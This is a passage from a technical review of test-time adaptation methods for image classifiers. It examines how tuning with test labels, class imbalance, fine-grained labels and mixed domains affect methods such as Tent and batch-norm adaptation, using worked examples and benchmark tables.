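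When the model carries its updates forward, choosing the best step for each batch can reduce accuracy on later batches. In Zhao and colleagues' test of SHOT, this choice improved accuracy on the first several batches, but accuracy then fell quickly. Suppose the model classifies 48 of 64 images correctly after two steps and 49 after 40 steps. Using the labels to choose the more accurate step means taking 40 steps, so the model changes far more before the next batch to gain one correct answer. To limit this problem, Zhao and colleagues also searched over combinations of learning rates and numbers of steps.

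Nobody could tune this way in real use, so the scores overstate how well adaptation works. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird, Tent lowered the error in the worst group of images from 29.1% to 24.2% when it carried its updates forward. Zhao and colleagues conclude that this gain depends on an impractical way of choosing settings. The scores are still not a strict upper limit, because the remaining settings came from earlier papers.

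Even with this help, Tent gained only 1.6 points on Office-Home, compared with 16.8 on PACS. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the difference, since Zhao and colleagues tuned Tent the same way on both datasets.

### Defaults that fail elsewhere

Zhang, Shen and colleagues ran Tent with a learning rate of 0.001 on every dataset. On PACS, Tent scored about 2 points higher with Adam than with SGD. On VisDA, the source model's average precision was 64.7%. Tent raised it to 65.7% with SGD but lowered it to 26.5% with Adam. Tent also did far worse with Adam than with SGD on Camelyon17 and iWildCam.

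As on Camelyon17, the large number of updates is a plausible reason for Adam's collapse, since VisDA's test set of about 55,000 images makes 430 batches of 128. Zhang, Shen and colleagues did not tune either optimizer, so a lower learning rate might have prevented the collapse. SGD's average precision on VisDA also fell, to 22.0%, with eight images per batch and therefore 16 times as many updates.

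The best learning rate also depends on the source model. Rusak and colleagues adapted three ResNeXt-101 networks to the same corrupted ImageNet images. The table gives the mean corruption error (lower is better) after one pass of entropy minimization.

| Training of the network | Before the first update | Learning rate 0.00025 | Learning rate 0.0025 | Learning rate 0.0125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 53.6 | 43.0 | 92.2 | Diverged |
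| ImageNet with heavily altered images | 37.4 | 35.4 | 46.4 | Diverged |
| 3.5 billion weakly labelled images | 47.4 | 40.9 | 40.4 | 58.6 |

A learning rate of 0.0025 was the best of the three for the network trained on 3.5 billion images, but it made the standard network much worse. These results are hard to reconcile with Rusak and colleagues' description of this kind of adaptation as robust to the choice of settings.

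### Tuning for ImageNet-D

For ImageNet-D, Rusak and colleagues chose settings on four types of corruption that they did not use for testing. As a check, they also tuned the settings for each style on labelled images from the other five. With robust pseudo-labels, the ResNet-50's published mean domain error was 81.3 after tuning on the other styles and 76.1 after tuning on corrupted images. They took this as evidence that settings from ImageNet-C transfer well. The result may also suggest that settings chosen on five styles can be wrong for a sixth.

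However, some of the published averages, including the 76.1, do not match the errors for each style. The table also gives averages recalculated from those errors.

| Model and method | Tuned on other styles, published | Tuned on ImageNet-C, published | Tuned on ImageNet-C, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, robust pseudo-labels | 81.3 | 76.1 | 81.1 |
| ResNet-50, entropy minimization | 82.4 | 77.3 | 82.4 |
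| EfficientNet-L2, robust pseudo-labels | 69.1 | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| EfficientNet-L2, entropy minimization | 69.2 | 66.8 | 66.8 |

If the recalculated averages are right, the two ways of tuning worked equally well for the ResNet-50. The difference of about 2 points for the EfficientNet seems real, and it matters because that model's error without adaptation was 67.2. Tuning on the other styles therefore made adaptation increase the error instead of leaving it roughly unchanged.

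### Whether Tent deserves better tuning

Rusak and colleagues object that researchers often compare new methods with an untuned Tent. Their example is the paper that introduced AdaContrast, which ran Tent with its default settings on VisDA-C and DomainNet. They expect a properly tuned Tent would have scored higher. Their results on ImageNet-C support this, although the effect was modest. With a ResNet-50, their tuned entropy minimization had a mean corruption error 1.9 points lower than Tent's 53.5.

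On FMoW, entropy minimization finished 0.7 points below the source model even after Rusak and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.05. The lowest rate changes the scale and shift parameters very little, so the model stays close to plain batch-norm adaptation, which had already lost accuracy on this dataset. Tuning the learning rate can only improve the updates made after the model has discarded its stored statistics.

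The weight given to the stored statistics is also a setting, and may be the more useful one to tune. On Office-Home, batch-norm adaptation made results worse, but Zhang, Qi and colleagues got a small gain by mixing stored and new statistics. The searches on FMoW and in TTAB did not include this weight, so they don't show whether a better mixture would have helped.

### Rules for choosing settings without test labels

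Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, compared several rules for choosing settings. They applied them to six methods on five datasets, including DomainNet-126, which gives 30 cases. For most methods, each rule chose among eight combinations of learning rate and momentum. Some rules use only the unlabelled test images:

- The entropy rule chooses the settings that give the most confident predictions.
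- The consistency rule favours similar predictions for an image and its altered copies.
- The density rule favours features that form tight groups with similar predictions.

Other rules measure accuracy on labelled images from the training domain or a different dataset, or on a labelled sample of 100 test images. The table shows the accuracy of Tent and MEMO on CIFAR-100-C with each rule. The last column gives the number of cases, out of 30, in which the rule did at least as well as taking the median setting.

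| Rule | Tent (%) | MEMO (%) | At least as good as the median (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 5.3 | 61.0 | 8 |
| Consistency | 59.6 | 59.3 | 13 |
| Density | 40.8 | 60.7 | 13 |
| Labels from the training domain | 59.9 | 60.7 | 15 |
| Labels from another dataset | 59.6 | 61.1 | 22 |
| Labels for 100 test images | 59.2 | 60.9 | 24 |
| All test labels | 60.2 | 61.3 | 30 |

The source model's accuracy was 53.6%, so the entropy rule had chosen a collapsed version of Tent. Tent minimizes entropy, and the rule picks the version with the lowest entropy. MEMO's results depended little on the rule because MEMO resets the model after every image, so a bad update cannot affect later predictions.

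No rule that avoids test labels matched the choice made with all test labels in more than four of the 30 cases. Cygert and colleagues got fairly good results by using the consistency rule for entropy-based methods and the density rule for methods that train on altered copies, but this combination became unreliable on harder test streams.

The choice of rule also changes which method looks best. When settings were chosen using all test labels, EATA ranked second and Tent sixth, but Tent did better than EATA under four of the five rules that use no test labels. Benchmarks that tune with test labels can therefore favour methods with more settings. The rules compare candidates only after each has adapted to the test images, which is possible with an archive but not when predictions for the first batch are needed immediately.

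### Work from 2025 and 2026

Some newer papers still take their settings from older ones. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) selects images using the same thresholds as earlier methods to keep the comparison fair, but reusing the thresholds does not show whether they suit the data. In medical image segmentation, where a model outlines structures in a scan, *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) reports that entropy and consistency are too unstable to guide tuning reliably across medical centres.

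*Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* uses the nuclear norm to choose settings on TerraIncognita without labels. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values of the table of predictions. It is high when predictions are both confident and spread across classes. If two images each receive (1, 0), the norm is 1.41, whereas (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 2. Like SHOT's diversity term, the measure therefore penalizes the collapse that the entropy rule rewards. The paper reports average accuracy 12.4 points above the best competing method, but its method is offline and differs from its competitors in much more than the choice of settings.

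### When unlabelled images cannot settle the choice

Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, ask whether unlabelled data contain enough information to choose between adaptation methods, or to decide against adapting. They analyse a model with a single feature and two classes. Suppose the classes are centred at −2 and 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the model separates them at 0. On the test data, the mean of the feature has risen from 0 to 1. There are two possible reasons:

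| What happened | Error with the threshold at 0 (%) | Error with the threshold at 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All values rose by 1 | 8.0 | 2.3 |
| The upper class now makes up 75% of the images | 2.3 | 11.9 |

Moving the threshold to the new mean helps in the first case and hurts in the second. A rule that uses only the mean can't distinguish the two cases, however many images it has. A rule that uses the full distribution of values could, because the two groups differ in size only in the second case.

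Even when all values have really shifted, adapting pays only if the shift is large compared with the error in estimating it. For classes centred at −μ and μ with standard deviation σ, and a batch of n images, Jhawar and Wang show that the break-even shift is approximately

√(μ² + σ²) / √n

In the example, this is about 0.28 for 64 images and 0.79 for eight. The formula fits the PACS results, where batch-norm adaptation raised accuracy with large batches and lowered it with small ones.

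Another test used DomainNet-126 to compare the source model, batch-norm adaptation, Tent, ROID and DeYO. Each received the same images once in random order and once with related images close together. The best option differed between the two orders in 33 of 36 comparisons, so in each of those 33, a rule that ignores the order would have been wrong for at least one of them.

| Basis for the choice | Best option chosen (%) | Average extra error (points) |
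|---|---|---|
| Always the source model | 45.6 | 1.93 |
| Entropy, with a 2026 selector called MORPHEUS | 46.7 | 4.89 |
| Statistics that ignore the order | 45.6 | 1.93 |
| 11 numbers that describe changes over time | 93.3 | 0.03 |

The selector uses the 11 numbers, which describe how the source model's predictions vary from batch to batch. It learned from other pairs of styles, where labels had shown which option was best. Its success may be specific to this test, because the source model was usually best when related images came together, and the selector may mostly have learned to recognise that order. On CIFAR-100-C with randomly varied streams, a similar selector was slightly worse than MORPHEUS. The selector also chooses only between methods with fixed settings, so a developer who uses it to pick Tent still has to find a learning rate.

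## Class imbalance and fine-grained labels

As the two-class example in the previous section showed, a feature's mean can change just because one class became more common. Batch-norm adaptation corrects for this change too, so it can cause errors under label shift. Experiments that vary only the class proportions confirm this. On PACS, severe imbalance turns a gain of about 1 point from batch-norm adaptation into a loss of 10. Fine-grained labels, such as the 65 classes of Office-Home, are a less convincing explanation for poor results, because batch-norm adaptation greatly improves results on one dataset with 1,000 classes and greatly worsens them on another with five.

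### Correcting a shift that never happened

Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, use the same two classes, centred at −2 and 2 with a standard deviation of 1 and a boundary at 0. The classes are equally common in training, so the overall mean is 0 and the error is 2.3%. In the test data, seven eighths of the cases are negative, which gives a mean of

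7/8 · (−2) + 1/8 · 2 = −1.5

No image looks different from before, and the old boundary still has an error of 2.3%. Adaptation adds 1.5 to every value to restore the old mean, which moves the negative class to −0.5 and the positive class to 3.5. About 30.9% of the negative cases now fall above 0, while almost no positive case falls below it, so the total error is 7/8 · 30.9% ≈ 27%. Restoring the old variance as well does not change the error, because it stretches the values around 0 and leaves each one on the same side.

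Adding 1.5 to every value has the same effect as moving the boundary to −1.5. With these proportions, the best boundary is at log(7)/4 ≈ 0.49, because an ambiguous example probably belongs to the more common class. The error there would be 1.4%. Adaptation therefore moves the boundary in the wrong direction.

| Share of negative cases (%) | Mean of the test data | Error without adaptation (%) | Error with the old mean restored (%) |
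|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 60 | −0.4 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| 75 | −1.0 | 2.3 | 11.9 |
| 87.5 | −1.5 | 2.3 | 27.0 |
| 100 | −2.0 | 2.3 | 50.0 |

Mild class imbalance increases the error only slightly, but the error rises steeply as the imbalance grows. If all the cases belong to one class, adaptation centres that class on the decision boundary, so half of the predictions are wrong.

Burns and Steinhardt found the same pattern on CIFAR-10-C. They removed some classes from the test data but still let the network predict any of the original ten. They recomputed the batch-norm statistics from all the remaining images, so small batches cannot explain the result. With all ten classes, batch-norm adaptation raised average accuracy from 72.3% to 83.6%. Accuracy fell as they removed classes, dropping below 50% with a single class.

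They then kept the stored statistics in some of the network's 37 batch-norm layers. When they left the last 16 layers unadapted, accuracy stayed high even with a single class. Leaving the first layers unadapted did not help. Early layers respond mostly to edges and colours, which many classes share, whereas later layers respond to patterns typical of particular classes, so the mean of a late channel depends much more on which classes are present. The contrast between early and late layers was weaker on TinyImageNet-C, which has 200 classes.

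### PACS with unequal classes

Zhang, Shen and colleagues tested label shift on PACS by removing images so that class sizes fell exponentially from the first class to the last. At a ratio of 100 to 1, the largest of the seven classes makes up about 54% of the images and the smallest about 0.5%, which averages less than one image in a batch of 128. The source model is the ResNet-18 trained with MixStyle. The first row of the table uses the original images, which they treat as balanced, and the last row uses the same images sorted by class.

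| Test data | Source model, accuracy (%) | Batch-norm adaptation (%) | Tent with Adam (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original proportions | 83.1 | 84.3 | 86.4 |
| Largest to smallest class 10:1 | 79.9 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| Largest to smallest class 100:1 | 76.9 | 66.6 | 67.7 |
| Sorted by class | 83.1 | 37.6 | 37.1 |

Some classes are harder than others, so the source model's accuracy changes between rows and only comparisons within a row are fair. Batch-norm adaptation gains 1.2 points with the original class proportions, but loses 1.3 points at a 10-to-1 imbalance and 10.3 at 100-to-1. When the images arrive sorted by class, most batches contain only one or two classes, and the loss grows to 45.5 points.

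The benefit of correcting a real difference in style can still outweigh the harm from a moderate class imbalance. At an imbalance of 10 to 1, Tent gained 2.7 points on art and 2.3 on sketches but lost 3.2 on photographs. At 100 to 1, both methods lost accuracy on every style, and batch-norm adaptation lost the most on photographs (13.2 points), where the source model had the fewest errors to correct.

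Larger batches did not help. At a class imbalance of 100 to 1, increasing the batch size from 32 to 128 images lowered accuracy from 66.8% to 66.6% for batch-norm adaptation and from 69.4% to 67.7% for Tent. A larger batch gives a better estimate of the mean of the test data, but that mean is misleading when the classes are imbalanced.

In the same experiment on VisDA, with batches of 128, batch-norm adaptation lowered average precision by 2.8 points on the balanced data but raised it by 2.5 points at 10 to 1 imbalance and by 0.6 at 100 to 1. Imbalance evidently does not always cause a loss, but the reason for the different result is unclear because the network, the shift and the metric all differ from those on PACS.

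### CIFAR-10 with skewed proportions

For the TTAB benchmark, Zhao and colleagues tested label shift on uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images. They drew the class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, in which a smaller parameter α gives more skew. For ten classes, the average probability that two random images share a class is (α + 1) / (10α + 1), compared with 10% for equal proportions.

| α | Two images share a class (%) | Source model, error (%) | Batch-norm adaptation (%) | Tent, online (%) | T3A (%) | MEMO, reset after each batch (%) |
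|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 6.5 | 18.2 | 16.2 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 55 | 5.5 | 64.5 | 62.2 | 9.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 92 | 7.8 | 77.8 | 76.3 | 15.9 | 0.1 |

Some of this harm would occur without any skew, because replacing good statistics with those of a batch adds noise. On CIFAR-10.1, a set of about 2,000 newly collected images that closely resemble CIFAR-10, batch-norm adaptation raised the error from 12.8% to 19.0%. This 6.2-point rise is a rough estimate of the harm without skew. At α = 0.1, the error rose by 59 points, so label shift probably accounts for more than 50 of them.

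T3A, which keeps the stored statistics, did far less damage. MEMO had almost no errors at the strongest skew, but the test labels again determined its number of steps, which makes the result less impressive. If nearly all images in a batch belong to one class, pushing every prediction towards that class removes most errors.

A second experiment shows that the harm depends on the difference between training and test class proportions, not on imbalance itself. Zhao and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a network on skewed class proportions and tested it on corrupted images. When the test data had the same skew, batch-norm adaptation lowered the error from 12.6% to 7.9% and Tent lowered it to 7.0%. When all classes were equally common in the test data, batch-norm adaptation raised the error from 76.1% to 80.7%. A long tail of rare classes, as in iWildCam, therefore does not by itself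 imply a loss if the training data have a similar tail.

### How entropy minimization favours common classes

The gradient step can favour the common class even if every prediction is right. Suppose a batch contains 60 dogs and four horses, and the model chooses between these two classes. It gives every dog a probability of 0.8 for "dog" and every horse a probability of 0.7 for "horse". By the formula from the infographics example, z · p · (1 − p), each dog pushes the shared parameters towards "dog" by 0.222, and each horse pushes them towards "horse" by 0.178.

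| Batch | Total push towards "dog" | Total push towards "horse" |
|---|---|---|
| 32 dogs, 32 horses | 7.1 | 5.7 |
| 60 dogs, 4 horses | 13.3 | 0.7 |

The pushes toward "dog" and "horse" nearly cancel in the balanced batch, but in the other batch the push toward "dog" is much stronger. If the updates change the difference between the two scores by the same amount for every image, the model misclassifies all four horses as dogs once that difference has shifted by 0.85 toward "dog".

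Moving towards the common class can also help, since the best boundary in the first example moved that way. This may be why Tent did slightly better than batch-norm adaptation on the imbalanced PACS and skewed CIFAR-10 images. In both experiments, the new statistics had already caused most of the harm. But the entropy formula has no term that stops the move at the right point.

Predictions can become uneven even on balanced data. In *DELTA*, Zhao, Chen and Xia (2023) counted predictions on CIFAR-100-C images with Gaussian noise, where each of the 100 classes has 100 images. The table shows the gap between the most and least frequently predicted classes. "Grouped" means that images of the same class tend to arrive together.

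| Method | Gap, random order | Accuracy, random order (%) | Gap, grouped | Accuracy, grouped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 956 | 27.0 | 956 | 27.0 |
| New statistics, averaged over batches | 122 | 58.0 | 130 | 56.7 |
| Entropy minimization added | 270 | 62.2 | 469 | 57.1 |
| Entropy minimization with reweighting | 122 | 63.9 | 165 | 60.4 |

New statistics made the predictions much more even. With images in random order, entropy minimization then improved accuracy but more than doubled the gap. Zhao, Chen and Xia explain that the source model is already more confident about some classes, and the updates reinforce this difference. With grouped images, the gap grew even larger and accuracy hardly improved, probably because a single class can dominate many updates in a row.

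### Number of classes and batch size

A dataset with many classes might cause label shift in every batch, because a batch is too small to include them all. If C classes are equally common, a random batch of n images contains on average

C · [1 − (1 − 1/C)ⁿ]

of them. For Office-Home and batches of 64, this is 65 · [1 − (64/65)⁶⁴] ≈ 41 classes, so 24 are missing. For PACS, the probability that any of the seven classes is missing is only about 0.04%.

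The next table compares this number with the effect of batch-norm adaptation with batches of 64. The results for a ResNet-18 trained on several domains come from Zhang, Qi and colleagues, and those for a ResNet-50 come from Yu and colleagues.

| Dataset | Classes | Expected in a batch of 64 | Network | Batch-norm adaptation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 5 | 5 | ResNet-18 | −6.3 |
| PACS | 7 | 7 | ResNet-18 | +1.0 |
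| Office-Home | 65 | 41 | ResNet-18 | −1.2 |
| MiniDomainNet | 126 | 50 | ResNet-18 | −0.9 |
| DomainNet-126 | 126 | 50 | ResNet-50 | +2.3 |
| ImageNet-C | 1,000 | 62 | ResNet-50 | +13.5 |

Adaptation helps most on ImageNet-C, even though a batch of 64 images lacks at least 936 of the 1,000 classes. It hurts most on VLCS, which has the fewest classes. Zhang, Qi and colleagues attribute the loss on VLCS to varied styles within each domain and a small gap between domains, but they did not vary the class proportions, so they did not rule out label shift.

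Missing classes matter less than their number suggests because random batches have no consistent skew. For independently drawn images, the variance of a batch mean is

(variance within classes + variance between class centres) / n

This formula does not depend on the number of classes. Its square root is the typical error of the mean, which is also the break-even shift from the previous section. For the two-class example and a batch of 64, it is 0.28. The typical error would be the same with 65 classes whose centres are just as spread out, but a seven-to-one imbalance moves the mean by 1.5 regardless of batch size.

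### Similar classes and confident errors

Fine-grained labels distinguish classes that differ only in small details, such as the pens, pencils and markers in Office-Home. They could make adaptation harder.

First, the same error in the mean does more harm when classes lie close together. Suppose one pair of classes is centred at −2 and 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and another at −0.5 and 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. With a boundary at 0, both pairs have an error rate of 2.3%. If an error in the batch mean shifts all values by 0.28, the error rate rises to 2.7% for the first pair but to 9.5% for the second. Other classes can make the whole channel vary enough to cause such a shift, even when the two similar classes each vary little.

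Second, similar classes can lead to confident errors. A network may tell a pencil from a pen by its tip, which a simple drawing can leave out. The remaining features fit "pen" but not "mug" or "bike", so the network might give a drawn pencil a probability of 0.95 for "pen" and 0.05 for "pencil". The entropy of this wrong prediction is only 0.20, and entropy minimization would lower it further. Even a 50/50 split has an entropy of 0.69, just 17% of the maximum for 65 classes, so a filter that removes high-entropy images may keep the drawing. If many drawn pencils look like pens, the network makes the same error on them and the resulting updates add up, as they did for the infographics labelled "website".

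Average accuracy does not show whether this happens on Office-Home, because mistaking a pencil for a pen counts the same as mistaking it for a mug.

### Class count, similarity and starting accuracy

When a dataset has many classes, the classes are often similar and the source model often has low accuracy, so comparing PACS with Office-Home cannot show which of these three factors matters for adaptation. Some other experiments come closer to separating them.

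Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of starting accuracy separately. They saved a ResNet-26 at several stages of its training on CIFAR-10 and adapted each version to CIFAR-10-C, so the classes and images stayed the same. Versions that were more accurate on the corrupted images before adaptation were also more accurate afterwards, and SHOT could lower the accuracy of weak versions. However, networks trained with strongly altered images started with higher accuracy but gained less, so starting accuracy does not determine the size of the gain.

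No experiment described here varies only the number of classes. The closest comparison is between CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which have the same image size and the same kinds of corruption. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, and some are similar, such as its five kinds of tree.

| Dataset | Source model, error (%) | Batch-norm adaptation (points of error removed) | Tent, online (points of error removed) |
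|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 44.3 | 16.8 | 22.6 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 68.7 | 12.2 | 18.8 |

Both methods kept a large gain even though the number of classes, their similarity and the starting accuracy all became less favourable together. These factors could still have a greater effect on a dataset like Office-Home, where adaptation has less to correct.

Labels also can't explain why adaptation helps on some pairs of styles in Office-Home and hurts on others, because all 12 pairs have the same 65 classes. In the benchmark of Yu and colleagues, batch-norm adaptation helped on five pairs and hurt on seven. Low starting accuracy doesn't explain the losses either, because the source model was more accurate on the pair with the largest loss than on the pair with the largest gain. Labels could still limit the gains on all the pairs.

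Tent had much larger losses on MiniDomainNet, which also has 126 classes. In Zhang, Qi and colleagues' experiment, online Tent lowered accuracy from 65.1% to 48.5% with a ResNet-18 and from 71.5% to 46.7% with a ResNet-50. When they reset the model after each batch, the losses were about 1 point. MiniDomainNet has nine times as many images as Office-Home, so Tent makes nine times as many updates. The number of classes is unlikely to be the whole cause, since Tent still gained 1.7 points on DomainNet-126 after ten passes in Yu and colleagues' benchmark. Low starting accuracy is even less likely to be the cause, because the ResNet-50 started with higher accuracy and lost more.

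Similarity between classes remains the least tested of the three. A direct test could train source models to equal accuracy on two groups of seven DomainNet classes, one made up of similar classes and the other of dissimilar ones. If adaptation helped less on the similar classes, neither the number of classes nor the starting accuracy could explain the difference.

### Repairs for imbalance

The simplest fix is to keep part of the stored statistics. With a weight of 0.7 on the stored mean, adaptation in the seven-to-one example adds 0.45 instead of 1.5, and the error is 5.4% instead of 27.0%. But this also corrects only 30% of a real change in style. Zhang, Qi and colleagues tried several fixed weights and found that 0.7 worked best for PACS, 0.8 for Office-Home and MiniDomainNet, and 0.9 for VLCS. Their formula for choosing the weight also gave the stored statistics more influence in deeper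 layers on all four PACS styles, which is consistent with Burns and Steinhardt's finding that deep layers are more sensitive to label shift.

Zhao, Chen and Xia average the new statistics over successive batches. On CIFAR-100-C with grouped images, batch-norm adaptation lowered accuracy from 53.5% to 27.3%, averaged over 15 corruptions. With this change, accuracy rose to 63.5%. The average works because all classes are equally common across the test set. If seven eighths of all cases were negative, the average would converge to the same misleading mean of −1.5.

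The second repair reweights the images in the entropy step. It keeps a running estimate of how often the model predicts each class and divides each image's weight by the estimate for its predicted class. In the batch with 60 dogs and four horses, each dog would get a weight of 0.53 and each horse a weight of 8. The total pushes would then be 7.1 and 5.7, as in the balanced batch.

Class-balanced statistics correct the mean by computing a mean for each class and then averaging these means, so a common class counts no more than a rare one. Suppose seven eighths of the cases are negative and a new style adds 1 to every value, moving the class centres from −2 and 2 to −1 and 3. The average of the centres is now 1, which is exactly the shift to remove.

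| Correction | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 13.9 |
| Restore the old overall mean | 27.0 |
| Class-balanced mean, with the model's own predictions as labels | 10.0 |
| Class-balanced mean, with true labels | 2.3 |

Test-time adaptation has to use the model's own predictions, so it counts some negative cases as positive. These cases pull the average down to about 0.2, so one round removes only a fifth of the shift.

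*UniTTA* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested class-balanced statistics on corrupted images in 12 settings. In ten of these, images of the same class tended to arrive together, and some settings also mixed different corruptions. "Balanced statistics" in the table is an earlier version of the idea, from the TRIBE method. UniTTA also keeps separate statistics for each domain it detects.

| Average error (%) | Classes | Source model | Batch-norm adaptation | Balanced statistics | UniTTA |
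|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 42.0 | 47.0 | 30.1 | 20.7 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 100 | 46.4 | 68.1 | 43.8 | 32.4 |
| ImageNet-C | 1,000 | 81.7 | 90.2 | 82.5 | 69.7 |

Balanced statistics improved on the source model by 11.9 points with ten classes and 2.6 points with 100, but were 0.8 points worse with 1,000. More classes leave fewer images for each class mean, and most predictions on ImageNet-C are also wrong. The experiment does not separate these two causes of the shrinking gain.

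Part of UniTTA's advantage comes from the order of the images. It averages each image's features with those of the previous image, which helps when the two are likely to show the same class. On balanced data in random order, with one corruption at a time, its error on CIFAR-10-C was 28.4%, compared with 21.0% for plain batch-norm adaptation. Correcting for imbalance can therefore reduce accuracy when there is no imbalance.

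The evidence from datasets without artificial corruption is more limited. The clearest recovery on imbalanced PACS came from Zhang, Shen and colleagues' own method, which fits the statistics to equal numbers of labelled images from each class and then freezes them. At an imbalance of 100 to 1, it reached 78.4% accuracy with one labelled image per class, 81.9% with five and 84.3% with ten, compared with 76.9% for the source model. Labels can therefore prevent the 10.3-point loss from batch-norm adaptation, but this result doesn't show that a method without labels could do so.

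Zhao, Chen and Xia report that their method, which uses no labels, improved existing ones on YTBB-sub, a real-world dataset they introduced. Zhang, Qi and colleagues did not test their mixed statistics on imbalanced versions of their four datasets. Label-shift correction contributed little to the gain of Kim's UL-TTA (2025) on DomainNet. In a 2026 camera-trap study by Jeon and colleagues, correcting for class imbalance helped little by itself, even with correct labels, but it helped much more when they also trained fewer parameters.

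## Test data that mix several domains

Batch-norm adaptation can also fail when the test images come from several domains at once, even if all classes are equally common. It computes one mean and one variance per channel, so it can only remove a change that all the images share. Mixing artificial corruptions shrinks its gain on CIFAR-10-C and removes it on CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C. The evidence for the natural domains in WILDS is less direct. MABN, a method that learns during training to adapt to one domain at a time, beats standard training on iWildCam, Camelyon17, RxRx1 and FMoW. But on iWildCam, it achieves most of its gain in macro F1 before it adapts to a new camera.

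### One correction for several shifts

As before, two classes are centred at −2 and 2, with a standard deviation of 1 and a boundary at 0. The test images now come equally from two domains, each of which adds its own constant to every value. Adapting on the mixed images subtracts the average of the two constants, whereas adapting to each domain separately subtracts that domain's constant.

| Added in the first domain | Added in the second domain | Error without adaptation (%) | Adapted to the mixture (%) | Adapted to each domain (%) |
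|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 42.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 36.9 | 8.0 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 22.2 | 15.4 | 2.3 |
| 3 | −3 | 42.1 | 42.1 | 2.3 |

Mixing domains does no harm when both shift in the same way. When the shifts are opposite, they cancel out in the average, so adaptation changes nothing. In the third row, only one domain is shifted. Adaptation lowers that domain's error from 42.1% to 15.4% and raises the other's from 2.3% to 15.4%, so the average error falls.

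### When the proportions of the domains change

A second problem arises when training and test data contain the same domains in different proportions. Burns and Steinhardt give an example with one class, which the model recognises by values below 0. In training, half of the class's images have values centred at −9 and half at −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The two groups could be night and day photographs of the same animal. In the test data, the first group makes up three quarters of the images, so the class mean falls from −5 to −7. Adaptation adds 2 to every value to restore the old mean. This moves the second group's centre from −1 to 1, so the model no longer recognises most of that group's images.

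| | Centre of the second group | Error in the second group (%) | Error in the whole class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | −1 | 15.9 | 7.9 |
| Test data, no adaptation | −1 | 15.9 | 4.0 |
| Test data, old mean restored | 1 | 84.1 | 21.0 |
| Test data, old mean and variance restored | 1.9 | 94.8 | 23.7 |

Without adaptation, the new proportions would have lowered the error, because the easier group became more common. Burns and Steinhardt compute the mean for this class alone, so label shift does not cause the mistake, and the class-balanced statistics from the previous section would not prevent it.

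Burns and Steinhardt found a similar effect in ordinary CIFAR-10 images. They trained their network on randomly cropped images, some with a visible border, but the test images are uncropped. In training, the borders produced a peak of similar values in an early channel, which is missing from the test data. Batch-norm adaptation raises all the remaining values, although the network already handled them well. This lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.8% to 60.3% on TinyImageNet. When they computed the new statistics from test images cropped as in training, accuracy rose to 94.8% and 64.0%.

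Even a single image can contain two shifts. Burns and Steinhardt blacked out the outer three quarters of each CIFAR-10 image. Batch normalization averages over all positions, so the black border distorted the correction for the unchanged centre, and adaptation lowered accuracy from 65.0% to 52.5%.

### Whether mixing explains the results on RxRx1 and FMoW

Rusak and colleagues suspect that mixed domains caused their failures on RxRx1 and FMoW. They add that each domain has few images.

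The small number of images is the weaker part of this explanation. It could limit Tent's accumulated updates, but it should not stop batch-norm adaptation, since RxRx1 has about 2,460 images per laboratory run on average and 20 patches were enough to correct most of the shift on Camelyon17. Mixing is more plausible, especially on RxRx1, where a shuffled batch's statistics are averaged over four cell types as well as different runs.

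The test suggested for iWildCam compares adaptation on shuffled images with adaptation on one domain at a time. It would suit RxRx1 better, because separating RxRx1's experimental runs would barely change the class proportions, whereas separating iWildCam's cameras changes them greatly. If mixing domains is why adaptation fails to help, adaptation should beat the source model only when the domains are separate. Rusak and colleagues did not run such a test.

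*Test-Time Domain Adaptation by Learning Domain-Aware Batch Normalization* includes a partial version of this setting for iWildCam. The source model, a ResNet-50, was trained on all the training cameras together, with an additional task that needs no labels. This task then guided adaptation to each test camera, using 12 images per camera.

| What adaptation changed | Accuracy (%) | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
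| Nothing (source model) | 70.5 | 33.2 |
| Means, variances, scale and shift | 68.2 | 30.5 |
| Scale and shift only | 71.1 | 33.9 |

New statistics were therefore not useful even when the cameras were kept apart, though an estimate from 12 images is noisy. Under Jhawar and Wang's formula, the break-even shift in the two-class example is 0.65 for 12 images and 0.28 for 64. A fairer test would use larger batches from each camera.

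### Mixed corruptions

New statistics can still help when the test data are mixed. In 2020, Nado and colleagues combined up to 19 types of corruption in CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, using batches of 500 images. The new statistics were sensitive to the mixing but still outperformed the stored ones. The test mainly measured calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

Du and colleagues (2024) measured error instead and found a less favourable result. The table compares corruptions that arrive one after another with corruptions in random order, with all classes equally common in both cases.

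| Error (%) | CIFAR-10-C, in turn | CIFAR-10-C, mixed | CIFAR-100-C, in turn | CIFAR-100-C, mixed | ImageNet-C, in turn | ImageNet-C, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.5 | 43.5 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 82.0 | 82.1 |
| Batch-norm adaptation | 21.0 | 34.2 | 36.2 | 46.5 | 69.3 | 82.9 |
| Tent | 24.0 | 59.4 | 81.1 | 91.1 | 70.6 | 91.9 |
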